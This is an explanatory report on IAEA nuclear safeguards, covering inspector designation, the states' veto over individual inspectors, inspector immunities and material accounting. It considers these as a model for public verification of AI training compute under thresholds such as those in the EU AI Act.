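# IAEA safeguards inspectors and state accounting systems as a model for verifying AI training compute

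## What are IAEA safeguards, and why compare AI compute to nuclear material?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The measures it uses for these checks are called safeguards. Inspectors compare a state's reports with the records of its nuclear plants, measure some of the material themselves, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. Since 2023, some people in AI policy have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence. In the version this report considers, inspectors would verify how much computing a company used to train a model.

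### From conditions of sale to a treaty

Nuclear inspections began as a condition of selling reactors and uranium. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for enforceable safeguards against the destructive use of atomic energy, but conceded that no such system could stop a nation bent on aggression. The United Nations then failed to agree on an international body to run one. Exporting states instead required buyers to declare that the goods were for peaceful use, and some sent inspectors to check. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how these bilateral inspections gradually passed to the IAEA. President Eisenhower had proposed the agency in 1953, and it was established in 1957. Its first safeguards procedures, in 1959, covered one research reactor in Japan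 that used Canadian uranium.

These early safeguards covered only the particular reactors or batches of fuel listed in an agreement, and the state could lawfully hold other nuclear material that no inspector ever saw. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 1970, changed that for most of the world. Under the treaty, the five parties that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In exchange, these states keep the right to develop nuclear energy, and all parties, including the five, commit to negotiating in good faith towards disarmament.

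It was easier to agree on the promise than on how to check it. When the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967, they left the article on control blank. The final text settled only the principle, and a committee open to all IAEA members then worked out what a safeguards agreement should contain. According to Carlson and colleagues, this took 82 meetings between June 1970 and March 1971, with nearly 50 states taking part. States and the IAEA have based their agreements on the resulting document, INFCIRC/153, ever since.

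### The two agreements and who has them

A comprehensive safeguards agreement, modelled on INFCIRC/153, puts all of a state's peaceful nuclear material under safeguards so that the IAEA can verify that none of it goes into weapons. An Additional Protocol, a further agreement based on a 1997 model, gives the IAEA more information and wider access so that it can also look for undeclared nuclear activity.

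The stated objective of the procedures in INFCIRC/153 is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and the deterrence of diversion by the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, for example 8 kg of plutonium. Inspectors are there to notice a loss early enough for other states to act, not to guard the material.

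Nearly every country has some agreement of this kind. By its own count, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, at more than 1,300 nuclear plants and other locations. Of these states, 182 had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 137 of those also had Additional Protocols. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, had older agreements that cover only listed items. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, used almost 1,400 surveillance cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 satellite images.

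The treaty does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Each has instead made a "voluntary offer" of some or all of its civilian plants and material, from which the IAEA chooses what to inspect. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA gives one reason for these offers, which was to ease the worry that inspection would put other states' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The five states' special status is awkward for anyone who wants to borrow the system for AI, because they include the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. Neither has ever been subject to the comprehensive inspection that the treaty requires of states such as Japan and Germany.

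Safeguards also have gaps in states without nuclear weapons. Such a state may use nuclear material for non-explosive military purposes, such as submarine propulsion, and the ordinary procedures do not apply to the material during that time. Some states with very little nuclear material still have a protocol dating from 1974 that exempts them from all inspections. There were 15 of these states in 2024, and the IAEA drew no conclusion about any of them.

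Even where both agreements are in force, the IAEA needs time to reach its strongest finding, the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state, declared or not, remained in peaceful use. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered at a meeting on the IAEA's safeguards report for 2025, 75 states had this finding. The IAEA was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements.

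### Plant operator, state authority, IAEA

Safeguards work at three levels. The plant operator, often a company, handles and measures the nuclear material and keeps the accounting records. The state authority, a national body above the operator, sets the accounting rules, collects the operators' figures and reports them to the IAEA. The IAEA then checks those reports on paper and on site.

Suppose a factory ships uranium fuel to a power station. The factory records the shipment and the power station records the receipt. The state authority gathers both entries and reports the change to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. An inspector who later visits the power station can compare the report with the station's own records and count the fuel assemblies. If the numbers don't match, the IAEA takes the matter up with the state, because the state is the party to the agreement and is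 responsible for what its companies do.

Inspectors are IAEA officials whom its Director General appoints and its Board of Governors, a body of member states, approves, though a state may still object to a particular person. They make three kinds of inspection under a comprehensive safeguards agreement:

- Ad hoc inspections verify a state's first report of its nuclear material, later changes to that report, and material that crosses a border.
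- Routine inspections, by far the most common, check records and material at agreed points in a plant, on a schedule or at short notice.
- Special inspections go beyond the routine effort or the usual places, when the IAEA considers that what the state has provided is not enough for it to do its job.

According to the IAEA's overview of the safeguards system, the right to routine inspection extends only to the places through which nuclear material should flow, so an inspector on a routine visit cannot move freely through the rest of the site. Special inspections could in principle reach further, but the IAEA must first consult the state and get its agreement to the additional access.

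The IAEA also cannot punish anyone, so enforcement depends on governments. If its Board of Governors finds that a state has not complied, the Board calls on that state to correct the violation and reports the case to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions.

### Training compute and the legal thresholds

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs fit the data. The total number of arithmetic operations used in training is the model's training compute. It is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. Large models need so many that people write the total as a power of ten.

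The usual way to estimate the total from the hardware is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is always well short of 100%, because chips wait for data from memory or from one another, and because equipment fails. At full speed, 30,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. At a plausible utilisation of 40%, the run would total about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP.

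Some laws now regulate AI models according to how much compute their training used. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. A 2025 California law on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. It requires developers of models above the threshold to publish information about them and report critical safety incidents, with heavier duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year.

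Lawmakers have adopted compute thresholds for practical reasons. A developer can estimate compute before training starts but cannot test a model's abilities until the model exists. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, and a high threshold exempts small companies and most university researchers. But compute is a rough measure, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. A fixed threshold therefore becomes a less accurate guide to a model's abilities each year.

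Both laws start from the developer's own count, which others may have good reason to check. The run in the example above is far over the European threshold but only about 4% over the Californian one. If its developer put utilisation at 38% instead of 40%, the total would fall to 9.8 × 10^25, below the Californian threshold. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates could not tell which utilisation figure was right, because the logs needed to check it belong to the developer.

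Even honest developers have to decide what belongs in the total. The Californian law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that shape a model's behaviour) along with the original run, but a company may still have to decide how to count a run it abandoned halfway, or the computing it used to generate artificial training data. Two companies could answer such questions differently in good faith and report different totals for much the same work.

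### Public verification

Public verification here means checking by a public authority, either a national government body or an international one. The authority may or may not publish what it finds.

Under its model agreement, the IAEA must protect any commercial and industrial secrets it learns, and it may share specific information about a state only with its Board of Governors and staff who need it for their work. It may publish even summarised figures on a state's nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the state agrees. Other governments mainly get the IAEA's conclusion. An AI inspectorate could similarly confirm that a training run stayed under a threshold without revealing how the company built its model or how many chips it owns.

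A private auditor hired by the developer may examine the same records with equal skill, but the developer negotiates the scope of the auditor's contract and controls whether it is renewed. A public authority gets its powers from law or treaty, and the developer cannot replace it with a more agreeable one.

### The idea of an "IAEA for AI"

The comparison with the IAEA reached a wide audience in May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Under their proposal, an international authority could inspect systems and require audits for projects above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. They also suggested that tracking compute and energy use might make the idea workable. A month later the UN Secretary-General, António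 Guterres, spoke favourably of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

These were sketches, and people soon used the phrase for different institutions. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, found it applied to proposals for a body that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI around the world. Under some more specific proposals, the body would monitor advanced chips and verify their safe use, much as the IAEA tracks uranium. Wasil also linked inspection to a separate plan for a single international laboratory, which would be the only place where researchers could work on the most advanced AI. That plan needs a way to detect the same research elsewhere, or the ban outside the laboratory would achieve very little.

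By September 2026, governments had joined the discussion, 21 of them through a joint statement. But there is still no shared view of AI's dangers like the one the IAEA grew out of, which was Wasil's main reservation.

The case for focusing on compute has a parallel in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article III aims to prevent the diversion of "nuclear energy" to weapons, but it applies safeguards to the much narrower category of nuclear material. Carlson and colleagues found no recorded explanation for the change of terms. They think it reasonable to assume that the negotiators chose what inspectors could verify at the time, and they add that nobody can build a nuclear weapon without the material.

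Compute has some of the same appeal as nuclear material. An inspector can count chips and ask for records of how long they ran, but cannot measure how dangerous a research project is. Developers have so far needed very large numbers of chips to train the most capable models. Chips resemble nuclear material more closely than compute itself does, because they are physical objects with serial numbers and owners, and an inspector can find them in a building. The operations they perform are over as soon as they happen, so counting them afterwards requires records.

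## How does the IAEA choose inspectors for a country, and how can the country refuse them?

After the Board of Governors approves an official as an inspector, each country where the official is to work can accept or refuse them. The IAEA calls this second step designation. An official can be designated for one country and not another.

### Who becomes an inspector

Inspectors are employees of the IAEA, not delegates of their governments. The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, requires the Director General to hire staff chiefly for efficiency, technical competence and integrity, and secondarily to consider member states' contributions and a wide geographical spread. Staff may not seek or take instructions from anyone outside the IAEA or disclose industrial secrets they learn at work. Member states promise not to try to influence them.

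*The Agency's Inspectors* (1960), a memorandum from the IAEA's Board, describes two proposals the Board once considered for choosing inspectors. One was that only regular IAEA officials should inspect. The other would have drawn inspectors from a broad range of member states, including both recipients and suppliers of nuclear assistance, and let either the inspected country or its supplier ask for an inspector of its choice on the team. The Board postponed the decision for about a year. According to the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), the Director General would appoint the Inspector General and all professional officers of the inspection division as staff officials, once the Board had approved their applications.

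An inspected state therefore cannot add anyone to the team, but it can refuse inspectors and send its own officials to accompany those who come.

### Designation step by step

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, designation follows paragraphs 9, 85 and 86 of the IAEA's model text, INFCIRC/153:

1. The Director General writes to the state with the official's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and any other relevant particulars.
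2. The state has 30 days to reply whether it accepts the official.
3. If the state accepts, the Director General may designate the official as one of the inspectors for that state, and informs the state.
4. The state grants a visa, if the inspector needs one, as quickly as possible.

If the state refuses a candidate at the second step, the IAEA must propose someone else, and the 30 days start again. A state that took the full 30 days to refuse each of three candidates would keep a position unfilled for about three months without missing a deadline.

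When a new agreement enters into force, the IAEA has no designated inspectors for the state, yet it needs to check the design of the plants and the state's first report of its nuclear material. Under the model text, both sides should complete the designations for this work within 30 days if possible. If they can't, the IAEA uses temporarily designated inspectors.

A slow reply to a proposed inspector can do as much harm as a refusal. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) lists both as things that can disrupt inspections. The Director General may designate only people whom the state has accepted, so a state can keep an inspector out by not replying. This breaks its duty to reply within 30 days, but the agreement attaches no automatic consequence to that.

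### The right to refuse

A state can reject a proposed inspector without giving a reason, since neither paragraph 9 nor paragraph 85 requires one. It can also object to an inspector after the designation, even years later. In both cases, the IAEA must propose an alternative. The agreement sets no limit on how many people a state may refuse.

The one check is on a pattern of refusals. If a state repeatedly refuses designations and this would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board "with a view to appropriate action". Paragraph 9 contains no number for "repeated", no test for "impede" and no list of actions. Other paragraphs give the Board two powers that could fit:

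- It can call on the state to take a particular step without delay, if it decides that the step is essential and urgent for verification.
- If it finds that the IAEA can no longer verify that no diversion has taken place, it can report the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

A state that disagreed with the IAEA about the meaning of paragraph 9 could also ask for arbitration. Each side would name one arbitrator, those two would elect a third, and the tribunal's decision would bind both sides. A Board finding that the IAEA cannot verify non-diversion is not open to arbitration. These procedures take time, and a single refusal does not start any of them.

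The Statute does not give states this veto. Article XII gives the IAEA the right to send inspectors "designated by the Agency after consultation with the State", with access at all times to the places, data and people they need. Because the article requires only consultation, on a plain reading a state could object to an inspector and still have to admit them.

The consent rule began with a guide that the Board attached to its 1960 memorandum and put into effect a year later. The guide already contained the 30-day reply, the right to object at any time, the duty to propose an alternative and the referral to the Board. The IAEA explained in 1961 that the guide's provisions bound a state only once a particular agreement included them. INFCIRC/153 later used nearly the same procedure.

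The 1961 guide left the Director General to judge whether refusals would impede inspections. INFCIRC/153 dropped the reference to his opinion, but the Board still considers a case only after he refers it.

### What changes under the Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol keeps the veto but reverses what happens when a state does nothing. Article 11 covers designation and Article 12 covers visas.

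| | Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Whose names go to the state | Officials whom the Director General proposes for that state | Every official whom the Board approves as an inspector |
| Time to object | 30 days to reply | Three months |
| Effect of silence | No designation | Designation |
| Objection after designation | Allowed | Allowed |
| Visa | An "appropriate" visa, as quickly as possible | A multiple-entry visa within a month of the request, valid for at least a year and renewable for as long as the designation lasts |

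Under Article 11, the state is also considered to have received the notice seven days after the IAEA sends it by registered mail, so the state cannot stall by disputing when the notice arrived.

The new rule is slower for a state that would have answered promptly, because an inspector may have to wait three months instead of one. But the IAEA knows in advance when the wait will end. The state is told about every newly approved inspector, not only those the Director General has picked for it, so the pool of inspectors available for that state grows unless the state objects. A government that wants to keep someone out must now tell the Director General instead of leaving a letter unanswered, which creates a record of refusals that the Board can count.

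*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reproduces a 1996 paper in which the IAEA's secretariat sorted its proposed reforms by whether existing agreements already allowed them. The secretariat considered a new agreement necessary for simplified designation of inspectors. It thought it could already ask for multiple-entry and long-term visas, because existing agreements allowed unannounced inspections, which could not work without such visas. The secretariat's draft protocol gave states two months to object to an inspector's designation and had no article on visas. The final text gave them three months and added an article on visas.

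If the IAEA had to apply for visas before each trip, the state would know that inspectors were coming, however little notice the plant itself received. For states without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA addresses this in its model subsidiary arrangements, the technical documents that set out how a safeguards agreement works in practice. The model provides for free multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year.

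Paragraph 9 still applies under the Additional Protocol wherever the two texts are compatible. A state with both agreements can therefore reject an inspector within the three months or ask for the person's withdrawal later, and the Director General can still take repeated refusals to the Board. In 2024, 45 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol. They had no treaty duty to treat silence as consent, though the IAEA would prefer that they did.

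### Notice, escorts and conduct on site

For most inspections, the state knows in advance who is coming. Under paragraph 83 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's notice must include the inspectors' names, the plants they will visit, the period of the visit and, if they are travelling from abroad, where and when they will arrive. The state gets at least a week's notice of a routine inspection at an ordinary power reactor. For a plant that processes plutonium, or uranium enriched to more than 5%, the minimum is 24 hours, because a state could turn that material into a weapon sooner.

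The notice also gives the state a final chance to review the team before the visit. The state may object to a designation at any time, and nothing in paragraph 9 prevents it from doing so between the notice and the visit.

The IAEA may carry out some routine inspections without notice, choosing them by random sampling. Where practicable, it tells the state only the general periods in which to expect inspections. It does not send the inspectors' names before an unannounced inspection, though the state already knows every inspector designated for it.

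The state may send representatives with the inspectors, provided that this does not delay or impede the inspectors. The Statute and the 1961 guide grant the same right on the same condition. The guide also let the state choose the inspectors' border crossings, routes and means of travel, but INFCIRC/153's paragraphs on inspectors' visits have no equivalent provision. Providing an escort for an unannounced inspection can be difficult for the state, because an official has to get to the plant at once. The IAEA acknowledges this but maintains that it may still inspect.

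Once inside, inspectors can check records, measure material, test whether the plant's instruments work properly, watch the operator take samples, and obtain duplicate samples for the IAEA. They may not run any part of the plant or give orders to its staff, so they have to ask the operator to open a container or move a fuel assembly. They must also avoid delaying the plant's work or affecting its safety.

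These limits are older than INFCIRC/153. The 1968 safeguards rules, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), already barred inspectors from operating plants or directing staff. The rules also barred the IAEA from asking a state to stop building or running a plant unless the Board had explicitly decided on it. An inspector who finds something wrong cannot halt the work. Under the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board.

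### Immunities

A host government may dislike what inspectors find, and it controls the police. The *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) therefore protects inspectors during inspections and on the way to and from them. Host authorities may not arrest or detain them, or seize their personal baggage. Their papers are inviolable, and they may communicate with the IAEA in code and by sealed bag. No court may try them for what they say or do in their official work, even after they leave the job. If a state has not joined this agreement, its safeguards agreement still requires it to give inspectors enough protection to work effectively.

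The immunity exists for the IAEA's benefit, not the inspector's. The IAEA must waive it when the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the IAEA's interests. A state that suspects abuse must first consult the IAEA. If they cannot settle the dispute, it goes to the International Court of Justice unless they agree on another route. If the state wins, it may withdraw the privilege in question, but not in a way that stops the IAEA from performing its main functions.

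Expelling an inspector is harder still, because a government may not order one out of the country for official activities. It may expel an inspector who abuses the privilege of residence through activities outside the job, but for ordinary officials the foreign minister must approve the order, and may do so only after consultation with the Director General. The Director General can then appear in the expulsion proceedings on the inspector's behalf.

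These protections are odd given paragraph 9. A government needs evidence of misconduct outside the job to expel an inspector, and it has to go through its foreign minister. But it can keep the same inspector from ever coming back just by objecting to the designation, without giving a reason.

### Is the veto justified?

Inspectors' immunities give a state a reason to want a say in who is sent. The state admits foreign nationals to some of its most sensitive plants, and it cannot search their papers or prosecute them for their official acts. If an inspector learns how an enrichment plant works and later passes that on, the state can complain to the IAEA but cannot take the information back. Refusing an inspector in advance is one of the few protections against a particular individual that the state controls by itself.

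No state has to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the right to object to the occasional inspector may also make intrusive inspection easier for governments to accept. It is hard to know how many would have refused to sign without it. But the Board wrote this right into its guide when the IAEA had hardly anything to inspect, which suggests that member states cared about it from the start.

Protecting secrets is the more familiar argument, and I think it carries less weight than it seems to.

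Several other rules already protect a state's secrets. Inspectors have a duty of secrecy. If a state regards certain design information as especially sensitive, it can ask the IAEA to examine it on the state's own premises instead of taking it away. The Additional Protocol also requires a confidentiality regime, covering terms of employment and procedures for breaches, which the Board approves and periodically reviews. These rules apply to every inspector. The veto adds protection when a state distrusts one person in particular, such as a national of a hostile neighbour or a former employee of a competitor. Such cases can be serious, but a state can refuse inspectors in other cases too.

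The objection to the veto is that the inspected state helps decide who inspects it. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, quotes paragraph 85 under the heading "Inspectors are approved by the inspected". The greater danger is that a state will refuse the few inspectors most likely to find violations, since the Board could hardly overlook a state that refused everyone.

Suppose the IAEA has six inspectors who are experts on enrichment plants, and a state with such a plant refuses four of them. The IAEA proposes four others who can count cylinders and compare a logbook with a report but know less about enrichment. The inspections take place on schedule, so the state can argue that it has not impeded them, but the team is less likely to notice pipework that doesn't fit the declared design. Iran did withdraw the designations of several experienced inspectors, including enrichment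 experts, according to Iran Watch's *Joint Statement by the US, France, Germany, and the UK* (2023).

This is a stronger argument against leaving the right open-ended than against letting states refuse individuals at all. A state with a real grievance against one inspector needs only one refusal, and the IAEA can replace that inspector if it has others with the same skills. Paragraph 9 allows far more refusals than this, provided inspections can still go ahead, even if the remaining inspectors are less likely to find a problem. The damage from a refusal therefore depends largely on how many equally qualified inspectors remain. A new inspectorate for AI compute would probably start with few specialists who could check a developer's training logs, so the same veto could harm it more than it harms the IAEA.

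## What does a state's own accounting system do?

An IAEA inspector's main task is to check the accounts a state keeps of its nuclear material. Paragraph 7 of INFCIRC/153 requires every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement to run a state accounting system that tracks all nuclear material under the agreement.

### Why states keep their own accounts

Governments had always taken some part in safeguards, but how much varied with national practice. The committee that drafted INFCIRC/153 in 1970 and 1971 made participation a duty. According to the IAEA's mid-1970s article *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, the committee's basic idea was that a national organisation in each state should do as much of the groundwork for international safeguards as possible. Paragraph 31 therefore requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's system and not to repeat its work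 unnecessarily.

INFCIRC/153 doesn't give reasons for this choice, but its other paragraphs suggest some. The IAEA must keep its costs down, ask only for the information it needs and avoid undue interference in the running of plants. If it kept the accounts itself, it would need many more staff on site and would learn much more about each company's business. It also lacks a government's power to make accurate accounts a condition of a company's licence and to punish the company for false ones.

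States also have their own reasons to keep track of nuclear material, since an employee could steal it or a company could lose it. A group of experts that met in Tokyo in 1973 to advise the IAEA concluded that a state's system is there to prevent diversion by "operators, individuals or groups within its jurisdiction". The IAEA must also consider that the government itself may be diverting the material. A government could keep excellent accounts, catch every thief and still send the IAEA false reports, so the IAEA can use a state's work but cannot hand over its responsibility for detecting diversion.

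### The work of the state authority

The state authority needs a legal basis. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) advises states to require a licence for acquiring, holding, using or disposing of nuclear material, and to control imports and exports. The law should also give both national and IAEA inspectors access to plants during construction, operation and decommissioning. Some states put detailed accounting rules in each licence, while others set general requirements and let the operator propose how to meet them. According to the handbook, there is no evidence that either method is better.

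The state authority also has to know where the accounts begin and end. INFCIRC/153 leaves out mining and ore processing. Full accounting begins when uranium or thorium pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. It ends when another state takes responsibility for the material, or when the IAEA determines that the material has been used up, is too dilute for any relevant nuclear use, or is practically impossible to recover. A state can also have limited amounts exempted, including up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

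Between those points, paragraph 32 requires operators to have a way to measure the material they receive, produce, ship, lose and hold, and to estimate how accurate those measurements are. The measurements must meet the latest international standards or be of equivalent quality. The paragraph also requires procedures for stocktaking and for dealing with differences between shippers' and receivers' measurements and with unmeasured material that has built up in the plant.

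Operators keep two sets of records for at least five years. The accounting records show how much material there is and how the amount has changed. The operating records show how the operator arrived at those figures, for example how staff calibrated a tank, took a sample or carried out a stocktake. An inspector who doubts a figure can use the operating records to trace it to the original measurement.

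The state authority checks that operators follow the rules, but some authorities check more thoroughly than others. The mid-1970s article describes two levels. At "level I", the authority makes sure operators can account for their material. At "level II", it continuously verifies that their accounts are correct, which is close to what the IAEA does. Most states were content with level I at the time.

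The state must send the IAEA a special report without delay if something unusual suggests a loss of nuclear material above an agreed limit. It must also do so if the material's containment, such as a locked store, has changed unexpectedly in a way that could have let someone remove material.

### Material balance areas

A state must know where its nuclear material should be to tell whether any is missing. It therefore divides its nuclear plants into material balance areas. In each area, the operator must be able to measure all the material that enters or leaves, and to determine the stock inside when necessary.

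Most plants are a single material balance area. A large, complicated plant may have several, such as a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. A state can also combine several small users, such as laboratories, into one area. The operator takes measurements at agreed places called key measurement points, for example where material arrives, where it leaves and where it is stored.

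The state reports material that crosses the boundary of an area, but not material that only moves within it, so larger areas mean fewer reports. But if material goes missing from a large area, there are more places to look and more people who might have taken it. Smaller areas make a loss easier to locate, though the operator has to take more measurements.

The boundaries can also help protect secrets. At a state's request, the IAEA may agree to a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors can then account for the material as it enters and leaves the step, with less need to know what happens in between.

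### What the state reports

A new agreement starts with an initial report of all the nuclear material that it covers. The state must send this within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. From then on, the IAEA receives three main reports for each material balance area:

| Report | What it contains | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory change report | Every increase or decrease, batch by batch, with the date and, where relevant, the areas that sent and received the material | 30 days after the end of the month in which the change happened or the operator established it |
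| Physical inventory listing | Every batch present at a stocktake and the measurement point where it was | Sent with the material balance report |
| Material balance report | Totals for the period between two stocktakes: opening stock, increases, decreases, the stock there should be, the stock the operator found, and the difference | 30 days after the stocktake |

A batch is a quantity of material described by one set of measurements or specifications. It may be a single fuel assembly, several identical ones, or an amount of powder.

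Some inventory changes happen without any delivery. A reactor uses up uranium and produces plutonium inside its fuel, and both changes go into the accounts. Nobody can weigh the plutonium while still in the fuel, but the operator can calculate the amount from the power the reactor has generated. Losses during processing or in accidents also count as changes, as does material sent to waste.

If a report contains a mistake, the state has to correct it, and the IAEA's information system keeps a record of every change. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 127 states had joined its secure web portal for reports and other communications by the end of June 2025.

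### The material balance

The calculation at the centre of these reports is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. Its books say that 120 kg should be left. At the stocktake, staff find 118 kg:

100 + 500 − 480 − 118 = 2 kg

The plant has 2 kg of material unaccounted for. If staff had found 121 kg, the figure would be −1 kg, meaning the plant held more than its books showed. A full balance would also include anything produced, used up or discarded.

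Part of a discrepancy may come from the delivery. The receiving plant first reports the shipper's figure, here 500 kg. If it then measures the delivery at 499 kg, it reports a shipper/receiver difference of 1 kg. That reduces the expected stock to 119 kg and the material unaccounted for to 1 kg. The other kilogram is now listed separately in the accounts, and both plants may have to explain it.

A plant can have material unaccounted for even when nobody has taken any, because a scale was slightly wrong, powder stuck to the inside of a pipe, or someone copied a number incorrectly. The IAEA's handbook treats the figure as an estimate of how much material could have been available for diversion. It compares a nuclear plant with a bank, whose accounts can show that money is missing whether a robber or a cashier took it. But unlike the value printed on a banknote, the amount of uranium in a drum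 of uranium oxide cannot be known exactly, because every measurement has some error.

A balance of zero doesn't prove that everything is in place either. If the plant's manager had taken the missing 2 kg, he could have recorded shipments of 482 kg instead of 480 kg:

100 + 500 − 482 − 118 = 0 kg

The books now balance. The fraud would be discovered only if the customer measured the delivery and reported 480 kg, or if someone else checked the shipment before it left. The material balance therefore depends on independent checks of the figures that go into it.

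### Countable items and bulk material

The fuel in a power reactor is relatively easy to account for because it comes in assemblies that staff can identify and count. If the books list 200 assemblies and there are 199 in the building, one is missing. Plants like this normally have no material unaccounted for, and the state does not need to report measurement uncertainties for their fuel.

Material is much harder to account for at plants that process it in bulk, as a powder, liquid or gas. These include plants for enrichment, chemical conversion, reprocessing and making fuel. Staff have to weigh, sample and analyse the material, so even an honest operator should expect the books and the stocktake to differ. A fuel factory can have both bulk material and separate items, since it takes in powder and ships finished assemblies.

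At a large bulk plant, ordinary measurement error can be bigger than the amount needed for a bomb. A reprocessing plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. A thief who took one significant quantity would remove only 0.1% of the year's plutonium, well within the normal error.

Better instruments would help, but the plant would have to cut its measurement error from 1% to 0.1% to bring the uncertainty down to one significant quantity. It could also take stock more often. With a stocktake every month, each balance would cover about 667 kg of plutonium, and a 1% error would be only 6.7 kg.

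Whether monthly stocktakes solve the problem depends on the kind of measurement error. Suppose someone removes 5 kg every month, which is too little to detect in any single balance but adds up to 60 kg over a year. If the errors are random, they partly cancel out, and the uncertainty over the year is about 23 kg (6.7 kg times the square root of 12), leaving aside errors in measuring the stock itself. The missing 60 kg would then stand out. But if the measurements are wrong by 1% in the same direction every month, the errors add up to 80 kg again, and the theft could still pass as measurement error.

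The IAEA recognised this difficulty in the mid-1970s. In its article, the smallest loss that a state system could set as its detection target was twice the expected measurement error. If the 1% in the example is one standard deviation, this minimum would be 160 kg for the annual balance. The article's only solutions were more frequent stocktakes and smaller material balance areas, both of which required more inspection and more money.

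INFCIRC/153 allows for this uncertainty. Paragraph 30 requires the IAEA, in its technical conclusion for each material balance area, to state the amount of material unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy. The IAEA still prepares a statistical evaluation of the material balance for every bulk plant that holds or processes more than one significant quantity. It also relies on seals and cameras, which can reveal that someone has moved an amount of material too small to show up in the balance.

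### Independence from plant operators

Plant operators supply nearly every figure in the accounts, and they may have a reason not to report a shortfall, because an investigation could interrupt production or put their licence at risk. If an operator also controlled the state authority, nobody in the country would be well placed to question the figures.

The IAEA's handbook recommends that the state authority be independent both of operators and of any body that promotes nuclear energy. A ministry responsible for building reactors might not want to find that plutonium is missing from one of its plants. The handbook also recommends that, within each plant, the people who keep the nuclear accounts not run production. Separation is harder when the state owns the plants, because the operator and the authority answer to the same government. Such a state has to make clear who is responsible for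 running a plant and who is responsible for its accounts.

Under paragraph 81(b), the IAEA must consider how effective a state's accounting system is when it decides the number, length and timing of routine inspections. One criterion is how far operators are functionally independent of the system, so this independence can affect how much inspection a state receives. Other criteria include whether reports arrive on time, whether they agree with the IAEA's own findings, and how much material is unaccounted for and how accurately that amount is measured.

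In the 1970s, the Board of Governors was willing to make a larger concession to states with good accounting systems. If a state's own authority continuously verified its operators' accounts, the IAEA could set a higher threshold for the losses it aimed to detect and check stocks less often than the state did. If the state's work fell below the agreed standard, the IAEA could return to the level of checking it used elsewhere.

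This arrangement saves money and gives states a reason to improve their accounts. It makes most sense against a dishonest company or employee, whom a strong state authority is likely to catch. It is riskier if the government itself wants to divert material, because skilled accountants would know which figures the IAEA expects and could make false records more convincing.

### Uneven state systems

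The mid-1970s article warned that the effectiveness of state systems might "differ widely". Some variation is reasonable. In its guide to setting up national safeguards institutions, the IAEA expects states to organise the work differently because their regulations and the size and complexity of their nuclear programmes vary. A country with one research reactor does not need the same system as one that reprocesses fuel. The EU's Euratom has a single organisation that checks compliance across all its member states.

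Many states have very little to account for. At the end of June 2025, 99 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol for small quantities of nuclear material, which suspends much of the usual reporting and inspection. Of these, 86 had a revised version with more obligations. The other 13 still had the 1974 version, which excuses them from inspections and from sending an initial report, so the IAEA has no opening figure to check.

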